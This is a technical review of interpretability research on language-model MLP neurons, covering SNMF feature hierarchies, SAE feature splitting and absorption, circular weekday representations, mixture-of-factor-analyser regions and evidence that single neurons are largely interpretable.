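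$$\text{coverage} = \frac{|P \cap \bigcup_j C_j|}{|\bigcup_j C_j|}, \qquad \text{diversity} = 1 - \frac{|\bigcap_j C_j|}{|\bigcup_j C_j|}.$$

Coverage is the share of the children's tokens that the parent also promotes. For example, if two children promote ten tokens each, with no overlap, and the parent promotes nine of those twenty, coverage is 0.45. Diversity is 1 if no token appears on every child's list, and 0 if all the lists are identical.

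| | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| Parents tested | 93 | 67 |
| Coverage by the real parent | 0.46 | 0.37 |
| Coverage in random pairs | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| Average coverage of a single child | 0.47 | 0.38 |
| Diversity of the real children | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Diversity in random pairs | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The real parents covered far more of the children's tokens than random features did. The scores may understate the similarity because a parent's list holds only 50 tokens, so a parent whose ten children promote 100 different tokens can't score above 0.5.

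A diversity score of 0.99 shows little more than that the children aren't copies of each other, though Shafran and colleagues take it as confirmation that the children specialise in different sub-concepts. Random features score just as high, because two lists of ten tokens from a vocabulary of more than 100,000 rarely overlap. The score also counts a token as shared only if it appears on every child's list. Three children that promote "wheel" and "road", "road" and "engine", and "engine" and "wheel" would get a perfect diversity score even though each pair of children shares a token.

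The average coverage of a single child can't rule out that one child is responsible for the result, although they also use it for that purpose. If a parent covered 94% of one child's tokens and none of the other's, the average would still be 0.47. When the children's lists have no tokens in common, this average always equals the overall coverage, so it adds no information.

The diversity scores are also hard to reconcile with the weekday experiment. If the effects in the weekday table add up, amplifying a complete weekday feature, core and exclusive neurons together, would raise all seven weekdays. The seven names would then probably be among the top ten tokens for every day, so two such children would share at least seven tokens and their diversity would be at most $1 - 7/13 \approx 0.46$. With all seven days as children, it would be at most 0.75. In the broader test, however, the children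 of a typical parent had almost no promoted tokens in common. Either the core has too little effect to put shared tokens in the children's top ten, or most families have no core like that of the weekdays, perhaps because parts of a car, for example, are less alike than days of the week.

### How much of the hierarchy comes from the method?

Shafran and colleagues conclude from the coverage scores that the hierarchies are properties of the MLP's activation space, "not artifacts of the SNMF decomposition". The comparison with random pairs can't support this conclusion, because recursive SNMF fits each parent to reconstruct its own children but never fits a random feature to those children.

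The overlap in promoted tokens follows partly from this fitting. If each child has only one parent, the regression formula for the features (without its small stabilising constant) makes the parent a weighted sum of its children:

$$z_{\text{parent}} = \frac{\sum_j y_j z_j}{\sum_j y_j^2},$$

where $y_j$ is the parent's coefficient for child $j$. Multiplying by $W_V$ preserves sums, so the parent's direction in the residual stream is the same weighted sum of the children's directions. The vocabulary projections add up in the same way.

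Coverage can be perfect even when the children share no neurons. Suppose three such children each raise a different set of ten tokens by 3 and affect no others. If the coefficients are all 1, the parent is the average of the children and raises all 30 tokens by 1. Since no other token rises, all 30 are in the parent's top 50 and coverage is 1. In a real model, later layers distort the effects, and setting small weights to zero removes part of each child from the parent, which may be why the measured scores are well below 1.

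A fairer control would replace the real parents with averages of randomly chosen fine features and measure how well each average covers the features that went into it. If these averages scored as high as the real parents, coverage would not be evidence of a hierarchy in the model. A clearly higher score for the real parents would mean that SNMF had merged features whose effects are similar.

The tree is also weak evidence, because reducing $k$ forces features to merge. When 200 features have to reconstruct 400, some must help reconstruct several fine features, whatever the data. To test whether the fine features fall into families, one could shuffle each neuron's weights across the features and factorise the result. This preserves how often each neuron occurs but destroys any relation between the features. If the families are real, 200 features should reconstruct the original 400 much better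 than they reconstruct the shuffled 400.

Joint tuning doesn't help either. All the $Y$ matrices are nonnegative in SNMF, so their product is a single nonnegative matrix, and

$$Z_3\,(Y_3Y_2Y_1Y_0) = Z_3 Y$$

is an ordinary SNMF with 50 features. A factorisation without any intermediate levels can fit the activations at least as well. However low the error of the four-level version, it is no evidence for the levels in between.

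Even a hierarchy that passed these tests might come from the text rather than the model. Song and Lee found a hierarchy in documents and images without using a language model. In *Learning the Hierarchical Parts of Objects by Deep Non-Smooth Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2018), a three-layer factorisation of face photographs produced mostly pixels and outlines in the first layer, the contours of facial features in the second, and whole noses, lips and eyebrows in the third. The sentences in the coverage test came from ConceptNet relations, so a sentence about tyres was likely to mention cars too. Factorising the word counts of the same 873 sentences would show how much of the tree is already in the text, and running the recursion on a copy of the model with shuffled weights would show how much depends on training.

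These objections apply less to the weekday interventions, because they divide the neurons by group membership and don't compare a parent with its own children. Whatever produced the tree, GPT-2 Large has separate sets of neurons that favour separate days, so a weekday group is made of parts with different effects. The interventions have not yet shown that the parts the groups share represent "weekday". Adding a set of unrelated tokens and some random sets of neurons to the experiment would probably settle this.

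### Feature splitting and absorption in SAEs

Shafran and colleagues describe merging as the inverse of feature splitting, in which one feature often becomes several narrower ones when researchers train a larger SAE on the same activations. In a 2023 experiment on a one-layer transformer, an SAE with 512 features had one for base64, a way of writing binary data as letters and digits. An SAE with 4,096 features had three. One responded mostly to letters in base64 text, another to digits, and the third to strings that encoded ordinary text. An SAE with 16,384 features had many more base64 features. Some features merged while others split, so the pattern wasn't a neat tree.

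Splitting a feature can be useful. Barez and colleagues point out that a feature that responds to every sense of "bank" might split into one for investment banks and one for river banks. It might also split into detectors for the word itself, which would be less informative.

In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) identified a more troublesome variant, absorption, in which a general feature stops responding when a more specific feature is active. They studied features for the first letter of a word. In layer 3 of Gemma-2-2B, one SAE feature detected words beginning with S quite well (F1 score of 0.81) but didn't respond to "short". A feature for the word "short" was active instead. Its direction had a cosine of only 0.12 with the direction for "starts with S", about a fifth of the general feature's cosine, but it was about five times as active.

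To check that this feature had taken over the general feature's role, they removed it and measured how well the model could still name the first letter. The score for "S" fell sharply. The drop disappeared when they left the feature's "starts with S" component in place and removed only the rest. They found absorption in every SAE they tested, and more of it in larger and sparser ones. However, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* cautions that the measured rates depend on hand-set thresholds and come with no estimate of false positives.

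Absorption occurs because it lowers the sparsity penalty. Let $w_1$ be the direction for "starts with S" and $w_2$ the direction for "short", both of length 1 and at right angles. The word "short" always involves both, so its activation vector is $w_1 + w_2$. An SAE with a separate feature for each direction needs two activations of 1, for a total of 2. If the "short" feature instead has the direction $w_1 + w_2$, a single activation of 1 gives the same reconstruction. If every direction must have length 1, the activation is $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$, which is still less than 2. Training therefore favours this solution, in which the "starts with S" feature can remain inactive on "short".

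Chanin and colleagues confirmed this in an artificial dataset with four features at right angles to one another. There were fewer features than dimensions, so superposition was not involved. The SAE recovered all four features perfectly when they occurred independently. But when one feature occurred only together with another, the SAE learned a direction combining the two, and its latent for the more general feature did not fire when both were present.

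The weekday features found by SNMF resemble absorbing features. Each contains the core neurons as well as neurons specific to its day, just as the "short" feature contains the direction for "starts with S". Shafran and colleagues interpret this as composition by the model, while Chanin and colleagues interpret a similar arrangement as a fault of the SAE. These interpretations are compatible. Absorption arises when a specific property always comes with a general one, and the core neurons may be how the model represents the general one. But SNMF and SAEs would both combine the two properties in a single feature even if the model computed them separately.

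*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) offers a single explanation for both splitting and absorption. A sparse dictionary that stores a general feature and a more specific one separately is almost never optimal. It can improve by having one feature for each subcategory, which is splitting. Absorption is the same solution with an extra subcategory for "none of the others", and the general feature now represents only that.

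### Do shared neurons explain splitting?

Shafran and colleagues suggest that splitting reflects how the model combines neurons, and need not be a by-product of SAE training. Shared neurons would explain why the narrower features point in similar directions. If two features share 100 core neurons and each has 54 exclusive ones, all with equal weights, the cosine between their lists of weights is $100/154 \approx 0.65$. A small dictionary would have room only for the core, while a larger one could separate the days.

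But features also split when the data has no finer categories for them to represent. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* describes an experiment by Makelov and colleagues with data from two round clusters in 100 dimensions, with no finer categories inside either cluster. A dictionary with 1,000 randomly constructed features achieved a better combination of reconstruction error and sparsity than the best dictionary with two. In GPT-2 Small, the same researchers found a single yes-or-no property spread over at least ten SAE features, which responded to small, mostly separate sets of prompts with no clear meaning. The survey found no study showing that such features have distinct roles in the model.

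The opposite can happen too, when a sparsity penalty favours one broad feature over several narrow ones. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, calculated when this pays off. Suppose $k$ related concepts, such as apple, banana and pear, are active together. Each consists of a common direction and a part of its own with length $\alpha$, and each feature in use costs $\lambda$. Using a separate feature for every concept costs $\lambda k$ and leaves no error. Using one shared feature costs $\lambda$ but leaves a squared error of $k\alpha^2$. The shared feature is cheaper when

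$$\lambda > \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}.$$

For three concepts with $\alpha = 0.5$, the threshold is 0.375. Zhang and colleagues tried 30 settings on artificial data, and in all of them the switch occurred within 15% of the predicted value. The penalty alone can therefore cause a dictionary to acquire a "fruit" feature. SNMF has no such penalty, but reducing $k$ has a similar effect.

The closest SAE counterpart to recursive SNMF is the meta-SAE, an SAE trained on the feature directions of another SAE. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* describes one that Leask and colleagues built for GPT-2. It represented 49,152 directions using 2,304 more basic ones, about four for each direction, and explained 55% of their variance. In earlier work that Chanin and colleagues cite, a feature for Einstein broke down into parts such as "German", "physicist" and "starts with E".

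SAE features therefore share components, as the composition account predicts. But the meta-SAE analysis covered only the features' directions, not whether the components affect the model. The sparsity penalty can also create combined features by itself. *Tree SAE* (2026) gives the example of a single "red triangle" feature, which needs one activation where separate "red" and "triangle" features would need two.

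Shared neurons are a plausible explanation for some cases of feature splitting, but Shafran and colleagues didn't check whether split SAE features use the same neurons. One could test this by training small and large SAEs on the same MLP activations, so that each feature direction is a list of neuron weights, and choosing families of features in the large SAE that replace a single feature in the small one. If composition causes the splitting, the features in a family should share a core set of neurons, and amplifying the neurons exclusive to each feature should have a distinct effect on the model's output. If the exclusive neurons all have the same effect, or there are hardly any, the split is more likely to come from the sparsity penalty.

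## Do sums of fixed neuron groups match the geometry of activations?

SNMF treats every activation vector in a layer as a nonnegative sum of the same fixed features. Only a feature's strength can change from one token to the next, so its contribution always lies along one fixed ray. This suits a concept that is present to some degree, such as "Monday". It works less well for the day of the week if the model represents it as a position on a circle, because the direction can then change while the length stays the same.

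### The circle of weekdays

*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud et al., 2024) looks for concepts that need more than one dimension. The paper calls a multi-dimensional feature reducible if some choice of axes splits it into parts that vary independently, or into parts that never occur together. A dog-breed feature with one direction per breed would be reducible, because a dog has only one breed. A circle is irreducible, because its horizontal and vertical coordinates constrain each other.

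They clustered the dictionary directions of SAEs trained on the residual stream of GPT-2 Small, grouping directions that pointed in similar ways. They then rebuilt the activations from one cluster at a time and ran PCA on the reconstructions. In layer 7, the days of the week lay around a circle in calendar order in one cluster's reconstruction, and other clusters gave similar circles for the months and for the years of the twentieth century. The circles usually appeared in the second and third principal components. The first component measured intensity, so the whole shape was closer to a cone.

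Larger models use such circles, at least for some tasks. On prompts such as "Two days from Monday is", Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 correctly and Llama 3 8B answered 29. Engels and colleagues moved the starting day to another position on the circle and set the rest of that token's activation to its average. In early layers this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation. GPT-2 has the circle but can't do the arithmetic. It got 8 of 49 right, about as many as guessing would.

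The circle of weekdays doesn't rule out sums of fixed features. Nonnegative sums of seven rays fill a cone, and half of Monday plus half of Tuesday gives a point between them, at 90% of the circle's radius. But SNMF treats the seven features as separate items, so if they form a ring, it shows only in how they overlap.

### What shared neurons imply

Suppose each weekday feature $z_i$ consists of the same core $c$ and an exclusive part $e_i$. The exclusive parts all have length $\ell$ and have no neurons in common with each other or with the core. Then for any two days

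$$\lVert z_i - z_j \rVert^2 = \lVert e_i - e_j \rVert^2 = 2\ell^2.$$

The seven days are all the same distance from one another, so Monday is as far from Thursday as from Tuesday. They form a regular simplex, the six-dimensional version of an equilateral triangle. This arrangement does not reflect the order of the days, and it is reducible under the definition above.

A simplex can still look like a circle when projected onto a plane. If the seven days form a simplex with its variance spread equally over six dimensions, each of their 360 possible circular orders, including calendar and alphabetical order, appears as a perfect ring in some plane. Finding a circle with a probe fitted to the calendar is therefore weak evidence that the days are arranged in a circle. The GPT-2 circles are better evidence because the clustering and PCA that found them did not use the calendar.

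For a real circle, neighbouring days must share more neurons than distant ones. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, proved a general result for word embeddings that applies here too. If the similarity between items on a loop depends only on their distance, the principal components are pairs of sine and cosine waves around the loop. For seven groups with equal weights, let $s_0$ be the group size and $s_d$ the number of neurons that days $d$ steps apart share. The variance along each of the two components in pair $m$ is then proportional to

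$$\lambda_m = s_0 + 2\sum_{d=1}^{3} s_d \cos\frac{2\pi m d}{7}, \qquad m = 1, 2, 3.$$

The pair $m = 1$ is the calendar circle. If each group has 154 neurons and every pair of days shares 100, all three values are 54, and the calendar plane holds a third of the variance, the same as each of the other two planes. If neighbours instead share 120 neurons, days two apart share 100, and days three apart share 80, the values become 115, 20 and 27, and the calendar plane holds 71% of the variance. Such groups can be built from 80 core neurons, 14 exclusive neurons for each day, and 20 neurons for each run of three consecutive days. A ring therefore needs many neurons that are neither core nor exclusive.

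Shafran and colleagues reported that days share more neurons within the weekend and within the working week than between them. These overlaps rule out a simplex, but suggest two clusters more than a ring, in which Friday would be as close to Saturday as to Thursday. If days in the same cluster share 120 neurons and days in different clusters share 80, a single axis separating the weekend from the working week holds 47% of the variance, and the other five dimensions split the rest equally. Shafran and colleagues don't discuss whether Friday shares more neurons with Saturday than Tuesday does, which would help to tell a ring from two clusters.

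The two findings can still both be right, because the overlaps are between lists of neurons in one MLP layer, while the circle is in the residual stream. Multiplying by $W_V$ can turn a simplex into a circle if the exclusive neurons of neighbouring days have similar output vectors. The weekday interventions in GPT-2 Large are weak evidence of this. Amplifying one day's exclusive neurons lowered the logits of its two neighbours by 1.2 on average, and those of the other four days by 1.8. Computing $f_i = W_V z_i$ for the seven features and comparing the distances between them would test this directly.

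The MLP layer may not need to build the circle. Karkada and colleagues found the same circle of months in simple word embeddings trained on Wikipedia, which have no MLP layers. They traced it to the text, where two months appear together more or less often depending on the time between them. The circle remained even when they removed every sentence that mentioned two months, because the use of many other words also varies with the season.

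### Seven points or a continuous ring?

A circle is a serious problem for fixed features only if the model uses the positions between the days. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) tested whether it does, mainly on Llama-3.1-8B. They moved an early-layer activation around the ring in equal steps and found that the model's behaviour changed little near each day and quickly between days.

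They also looked for something that might fill the gaps between days on the ring. Adding a clock time to the sentence rotated the weekday's representation by at most 6.3°, whereas neighbouring days are 44° to 60° apart. Irrelevant phrases such as "very rainy" had effects of similar size. Steering halfway to the next day changed the hour the model predicted by about a minute, while a step of the same size off the ring, in a direction associated with late and early hours, changed it by one to two hours. Prompts that expressed uncertainty about the day, such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday", mostly moved the activation towards the centre along one day's spoke, not around the ring to the other day.

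This is close to what SNMF assumes, with one ray per day and a coefficient for its strength. In ordinary web text, too, the preceding words mostly shifted all seven days by the same vector, as an added feature would. The step-like response is less conclusive than the other tests because changes in the weekday tokens' scores accounted for much of it. Weekdays are also discrete, and Gupta and colleagues left continuous concepts such as colour for later work.

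Experiments on small models trained on artificial data also support treating activations as sums of parts, but these parts have more than one dimension. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on sequences produced by five hidden processes running side by side. Tracking one process takes two dimensions. Tracking every combination jointly would take $3^5 - 1 = 242$ dimensions, while tracking the processes separately takes 10. The trained model used about 10, with each process in its own subspace at right angles to the others. If large models work similarly, SNMF's use of sums is appropriate, but each part needs more than the one dimension SNMF gives it.

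### Regions with their own directions

Shafran, Geiger, Geva and three co-authors dropped the single set of global directions in *From Directions to Regions*. They used a mixture of factor analysers (MFA), a statistical model from the 1990s that divides a space into regions and gives each region its own directions. They applied it to the residual stream, not to MLP neurons. An activation $h$ in region $r$ has the form

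$$h = \mu_r + L_r t + \varepsilon.$$

The centroid $\mu_r$ is the middle of the region. The matrix $L_r$ has ten columns, which are the main directions in which activations vary there, and $t$ contains ten numbers that locate the activation within the region. The last term, $\varepsilon$, is noise with a diagonal covariance matrix $\Psi$. The probability that $h$ belongs to region $r$ is

$$p(r \mid h) = \frac{\pi_r\,\mathcal{N}(h;\, \mu_r,\, L_r L_r^\top + \Psi)}{\sum_s \pi_s\,\mathcal{N}(h;\, \mu_s,\, L_s L_s^\top + \Psi)},$$

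where $\mathcal{N}$ is the density of a normal distribution and $\pi_r$ is the region's overall share of activations. Rotating the columns of $L_r$ leaves the model unchanged, so only the subspace they span has a fixed meaning.

In Llama-3.1-8B, one region covers the word "National". Steering towards the region's centroid promotes words that often follow "National", such as "Association", "Museum" and "Championship". Steering along individual columns promotes narrower sets of words, such as "League" and "Hockey" for one column and "Commission" and "Congress" for another. An SAE could have a separate feature for each use, but nothing in its dictionary would group those features under one word.

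MFA has been run at a far larger scale than SNMF has so far. The researchers trained MFAs with 1,000, 8,000 and 32,000 regions on 100 million activations each, for two layers of Llama-3.1-8B and two of Gemma-2-2B. Broad concepts such as emotions still spread over several regions. When a language model compared 670 regions with their three nearest neighbours, 61% shared a theme with at least one of them, and 20% with all three.

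### Localisation and steering results

The localisation test measures whether a method can find the part of an activation that holds one piece of information. The experimenter changes that part and checks whether the model's answer changes accordingly. Three tasks concern a place's continent, language or country, and the fourth the position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question. DBM and DAS are supervised methods. DBM learns which existing components to select, and DAS learns a new subspace for the task. The figures are percentage accuracies.

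| Model | Task | SAE | MFA | DBM | DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | Continent | 71.7 | 85.7 | 69.7 | 84.2 |
| | Language | 58.9 | 64.0 | 58.0 | 69.7 |
| | Country | 56.1 | 60.0 | 65.0 | 67.7 |
| | Multiple choice | 64.9 | 80.2 | 82.1 | 92.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Continent | 70.6 | 81.6 | 78.1 | 81.1 |
| | Language | 56.8 | 67.3 | 63.1 | 69.1 |
| | Country | 57.6 | 62.8 | 60.4 | 64.1 |
| | Multiple choice | 65.6 | 70.5 | 75.0 | 91.7 |

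MFA beat the SAEs on every task and DBM on five of the eight. DAS beat MFA on all but the continent tasks. Its lead was more than 20 points on multiple choice in Llama, where even PCA scored higher than MFA (74.3). MFA wasn't fully unsupervised here either, because it used DBM to select its components.

These results provide little evidence about the large maps, because the researchers used small MFAs for this test, with 25 to 250 regions, and trained them on the benchmark's own training prompts. On the place tasks, a factor analyser with a single region did just as well, so dividing the space into regions can't explain the advantage over SAEs there. The division did matter for multiple choice, where a single region scored only about 35% in both models. The offsets within regions also mattered, since using only the centroids cut Gemma's accuracy from 80% to 39%.

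The steering test used the large MFAs, with AxBench's scoring and the opening "I think that". Instead of adding a direction, the researchers moved the activation part of the way to a centroid:

$$h \leftarrow (1-\alpha)h + \alpha\mu_r.$$

In Gemma, MFA's median score was roughly double that of SAE features and difference-in-means. In Llama it was about a third higher, except at layer 8. Using more regions did not consistently improve the score. Unlike the SNMF test, this one included a prompt that named the concept. Prompting and ReFT-r1, a steering method trained on labelled examples, both beat MFA. The SAE features were again a random sample, so this comparison has the same weakness as the SNMF one.

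At $\alpha = 0.5$, the formula also halves the original activation, including whatever it held about other concepts. That may be why MFA's text was slightly less fluent on average. Adding the centroid instead worked much worse. In one layer of Gemma, its average score was 0.12, compared with 0.24 for the formula.

### What regions lose

An MFA can describe a concept with several dimensions, and it can place a new token without solving a new factorisation. But it doesn't describe an activation as a sum of neuron groups. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) points out that a mixture assigns each activation to one region and can't represent several as present together. The probabilities may be split between two regions, but the split reflects uncertainty about which one is right.

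SNMF can represent a token from a Korean court ruling with one feature for Korean and another for court rulings. An MFA needs a region for the combination, or a court-ruling region in which one of the ten directions happens to distinguish languages. Covering ten languages and ten subjects takes 20 features if the features add, but 100 regions if every combination needs its own. The experiments of Shai and colleagues suggest that transformers tend to use the additive arrangement. Another problem is that an MFA assigns an activation unlike anything in the training text to the nearest region, even if none fits.

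Neither SAEs nor MFAs had consistently lower reconstruction error. *From Directions to Regions* states that SAEs had lower error in every setting, but its figures show this for only two of the four layers when the MFA had 32,000 regions. In layer 8 of Llama, the SAE's error was several times higher than any MFA's.

The biggest loss is the link to neurons. An SNMF feature comes with a list of the neurons that produce it, whereas a centroid is a location in the residual stream, which every earlier layer contributes to. Knowing that an activation lies in the "National" region therefore doesn't identify the neurons that put it there. Fitting an MFA to MLP activations would restore part of the link, since each centroid and direction would be a list of neuron weights. Those lists would include almost every neuron unless the method also forced most weights to zero, as SNMF does.

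## Do single neurons already make sense without grouping?

An SNMF feature comes with a list of neurons, which helps only if a reader can find out what those neurons do. But if every neuron made sense by itself, there would be less reason to group them. The usual view is that single neurons don't make sense by themselves. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, describe each neuron as contributing to several features in ways that depend on context, and point to learned dictionaries as a remedy. In October and November 2026, researchers at Goodfire, an interpretability company, and in Anthropic's fellowship programme published evidence against this view.

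### The case against superposition

Cammarata, who works at Goodfire, took part in the research that popularised superposition. The best-known examples of superposition came from InceptionV1, an image classifier. One neuron responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In a circuit that Cammarata and Chris Olah found in 2019, a car feature seemed to spread into a set of neurons for dogs. They thought the network was storing the car feature among the dog neurons so that later neurons could recover it. Cammarata now says no later neuron reads that combination, and he knows of no other published circuit that fits this pattern.

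His experiments are better evidence than this rereading. He retrained the classifier with architectural changes that other researchers had introduced to help deep layers learn. The model size and the training data stayed the same, but the share of last-layer neurons he found easy to interpret rose from almost none to 99–100%. If the cause were superposition, which results from a shortage of neurons, changes that added no neurons should not have worked.

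He also trained versions of the improved model across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smallest versions covered coarser concepts. A small version had one neuron for many kinds of car, while a larger one had neurons for particular cars. If a shortage of neurons forced unrelated concepts together, the smallest versions should instead have had the most confusing neurons. According to Africa's (2026) summary of the essay in *David Africa's Shortform*, layers that Cammarata forced down to very few neurons also seemed to stay interpretable.

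The evidence from language models is more tentative. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimated that about 90% of neuron poles have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. Each neuron has two poles, one for each sign of its activation, and the model has about 1.6 million MLP neurons, so even 2% is more than 60,000 poles.

Two estimates from 2023 were far lower. *Towards Monosemanticity* gave the median neuron of a one-layer model 0 points out of 14 for interpretability, and an OpenAI project that Cammarata had started found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable. He attributes the difference to better tools and newer models, but the figures don't show how much each contributed.

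The 90% also depends on how many weak activations one counts. A neuron for Donald Trump responds weakly to MAGA hats and people connected with him. A neuron for the Titanic responds weakly to other voyages and steam engines, and some of its apparently unrelated activations occurred where the next word was "boat". The auditing tool missed this because it used only the preceding text. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and treats the percentages as a rough guide.

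### Recursive generalisation

Cammarata attributes most of the remaining polysemanticity to what he calls recursive generalisation. A neuron starts by detecting one thing and comes to detect related things during training, as a branch grows smaller branches. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy" at all. Someone who saw only the trained neuron would think it had two unrelated triggers. He also retrained InceptionV1 with its original architecture and tracked the least legible neurons he could find through training, and these too came to detect related things.

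Superposition would make the combinations arbitrary, because many other ways of packing the same concepts would work almost as well. If recursive generalisation is right, the training history explains each combination. But people can invent a connection between almost any two topics once they know that a neuron responds to both, so the training history is better evidence than the finished neuron. Another test would be to give raters pairs of triggers from the same neuron and from different neurons, without telling them which are which. If recursive generalisation is right, raters should find the pairs from the same neuron more closely related.

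But knowing the history doesn't make the neuron's activation less ambiguous. When the "iy" neuron fires, a researcher still has to look at the text, or at other neurons, to find out whether a spelling or a phrase about home repairs caused it.

### How many neurons can a model do without?

Tigges and colleagues, also at Goodfire, tested the case for neurons more systematically in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each of its MLP layers contains many small MLPs, called experts, and a router selects a few of them for each token. A shared expert also processes every token.

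The chosen experts in a layer have 4,096 neurons in total. On each token, Tigges and colleagues kept the 320 with the strongest activations, set the other 92.2% to zero, and left the shared expert alone. This raised the model's loss by 2.9%. Loss is the average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If the normal loss were 2.0, it would rise by 0.058, and the model would typically give the correct token about 6% less probability.

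Ranking neurons by activation may even understate how many the model can spare. Neuron $i$ adds $a_i v_i$ to the residual stream, so the size of its contribution is

$$\lVert a_i v_i \rVert = |a_i|\,\lVert v_i \rVert.$$

A neuron with a modest activation and a long output vector can add more to the layer's output than a neuron with a strong activation and a short vector. Ranking neurons by activation times vector length might preserve the predictions with fewer neurons.

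Tigges and colleagues found that neurons have most of their effect when their activations are above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd, two ranges that together cover 6% of a neuron's activations. If the percentiles refer to the tokens that reach an expert, an average of about 246 of the 4,096 neurons are in these ranges on each token, somewhat fewer than the 320 in the ablation test. The strongest activations are also the easiest to describe, so the researchers concentrated on them.

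### Modes and descriptions

Texts that activate the same neuron can look unrelated and still involve the same computation. Tigges and colleagues therefore traced which earlier neurons caused each strong activation and which later neurons used the result. They grouped these small circuits into modes, each representing one role of the neuron. Most neurons had a single mode, or one mode that accounted for nearly all of the causal effect. A neuron for Colorado, for example, had a rare second mode for tornadoes. They accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

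Tigges and colleagues included random directions in the layer as baselines, because a neuron's small number of modes would mean little if random directions had equally few. A random direction mixes thousands of neurons, so if neurons are the right units, it should have more modes than a neuron does, and those modes should be harder to describe.

They also had AI agents run experiments on neurons and write descriptions of them, then tested the descriptions in several ways. Given a description, a judge model distinguished passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This test resembles the detection test for SNMF features, and both are easy because random passages are usually about something else.

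A description can also score high accuracy in such a test and still be unreliable for detecting the neuron's activity in ordinary text. Suppose a neuron fires strongly in one passage out of 200, and the judge correctly classifies 95% of the passages that activate it and 95% of those that don't. Among 10,000 passages, the judge will identify about 48 of the 50 that activate the neuron, but will also flag almost 500 that don't. Fewer than one in ten of the flagged passages would activate the neuron.

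The simulation test was harder. A model used the description to predict the neuron's activation on each token, and the researchers substituted these predictions for the real activations. If $L_{\text{abl}}$ is the loss without the neuron, $L_{\text{sim}}$ the loss with the predicted activations, and $L_{\text{best}}$ the lowest loss such a substitution could achieve, one can write the recovered share of the damage as

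$$R = \frac{L_{\text{abl}} - L_{\text{sim}}}{L_{\text{abl}} - L_{\text{best}}}.$$

The result was 73%. For example, if ablation raised the loss from 2.00 to 2.10 and the best substitution could lower it to 2.02, the simulated neuron would lower it to about 2.04. This is a much stronger result than recognising the topic, since the predictions have to be useful to the rest of the model. But it applies to strong activations, and the denominator leaves out any damage the best substitution couldn't repair.

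A model also used the descriptions to write texts that activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. For this to work, a description must identify what activates the neuron, not just what its known examples have in common.

### Reading a neuron by what it adds

A neuron that fires on several topics may still have only one effect on the model's output. The "John" neuron in Llama promotes the same token whether the text is about a password cracker or a Gospel author, but an automated description of the texts that activate it doesn't mention the name. Shone and Dunlap therefore interpret neurons by what they contribute to the output as well as by what makes them fire.

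To read the output vectors, they used the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, a refinement of vocabulary projection that doesn't assume all layers use the same coordinates. It first multiplies a neuron's output vector $v$ by a matrix $J_\ell$ that estimates how a small change in the residual stream at layer $\ell$ affects its final value:

$$\text{vocabulary projection: } Ev, \qquad \text{J-lens: } E J_\ell v.$$

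The estimate is an average over many token positions. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, warn that some positions have very noisy derivatives that distort the average. They got better readings by computing separate matrices for clusters of activations and giving little weight to the bad clusters. *J-lens: a failed replication on GPT-2* found that the lens did worse than plain vocabulary projection in all 11 layers tested. The replication estimated the matrices from at most 150 sequences, while the original work used about 1,000. It therefore doesn't show that the lens fails in larger models, but it does make the choice of lens a possible source of error.

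With this method, Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. Whether a neuron adds unrelated concepts together matters more for superposition than how many topics activate it. If a neuron's output vector mixed recipe words and court words, the neuron would add both whenever it fired, and other neurons would have to cancel the unwanted part. Such mixtures appear to be rare, but the J-lens translates vectors into tokens, so it could miss a second concept that has no obvious token, such as a position in a list or a feature of syntax.

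Shone and Dunlap's figure, Cammarata's 90% and the modes of Tigges and colleagues are easy to confuse. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* (2026) points out that researchers use several criteria for whether a unit has a single meaning, and that a unit can pass one and fail another.

| Work | What it counts | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Cammarata | Jobs of each pole | About 90% have one main job |
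| Tigges and colleagues | Causal roles of each neuron | Most have one role, or one that dominates |
| Shone and Dunlap | Unrelated concepts that a neuron adds at once | Two in about 1% of cases or fewer |

The "John" neuron would score well on the third measure, but a judge who looked only at its activating texts could conclude that it has two functions. The three results support each other, although they measure different things.

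Shone and Dunlap also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning in most of them. SNMF has so far treated each MLP layer separately. If output vectors mean the same thing in different layers, a researcher could also group neurons from several layers by what their outputs add.

Their third finding is that they usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, and that these neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. For a question about the author of a Gospel, some neurons might add "John" and others might add words connected with the Bible. Each neuron can be interpreted on its own, but no single one encodes the fact, so explaining the answer requires identifying the whole set.

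### Neurons as detectors and steering vectors

In a second post, Shone and Dunlap tested whether single neurons are useful in practice. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose neurons using their descriptions, the passages that activated them most, and their J-lens readings. The neurons needed no further training or labelled examples.

Single neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. A classifier can combine evidence from many neurons, so a good group of neurons might close some of this gap. Some of the gap may also come from the labels, which the classifier uses to learn where to separate harmful text from harmless text.

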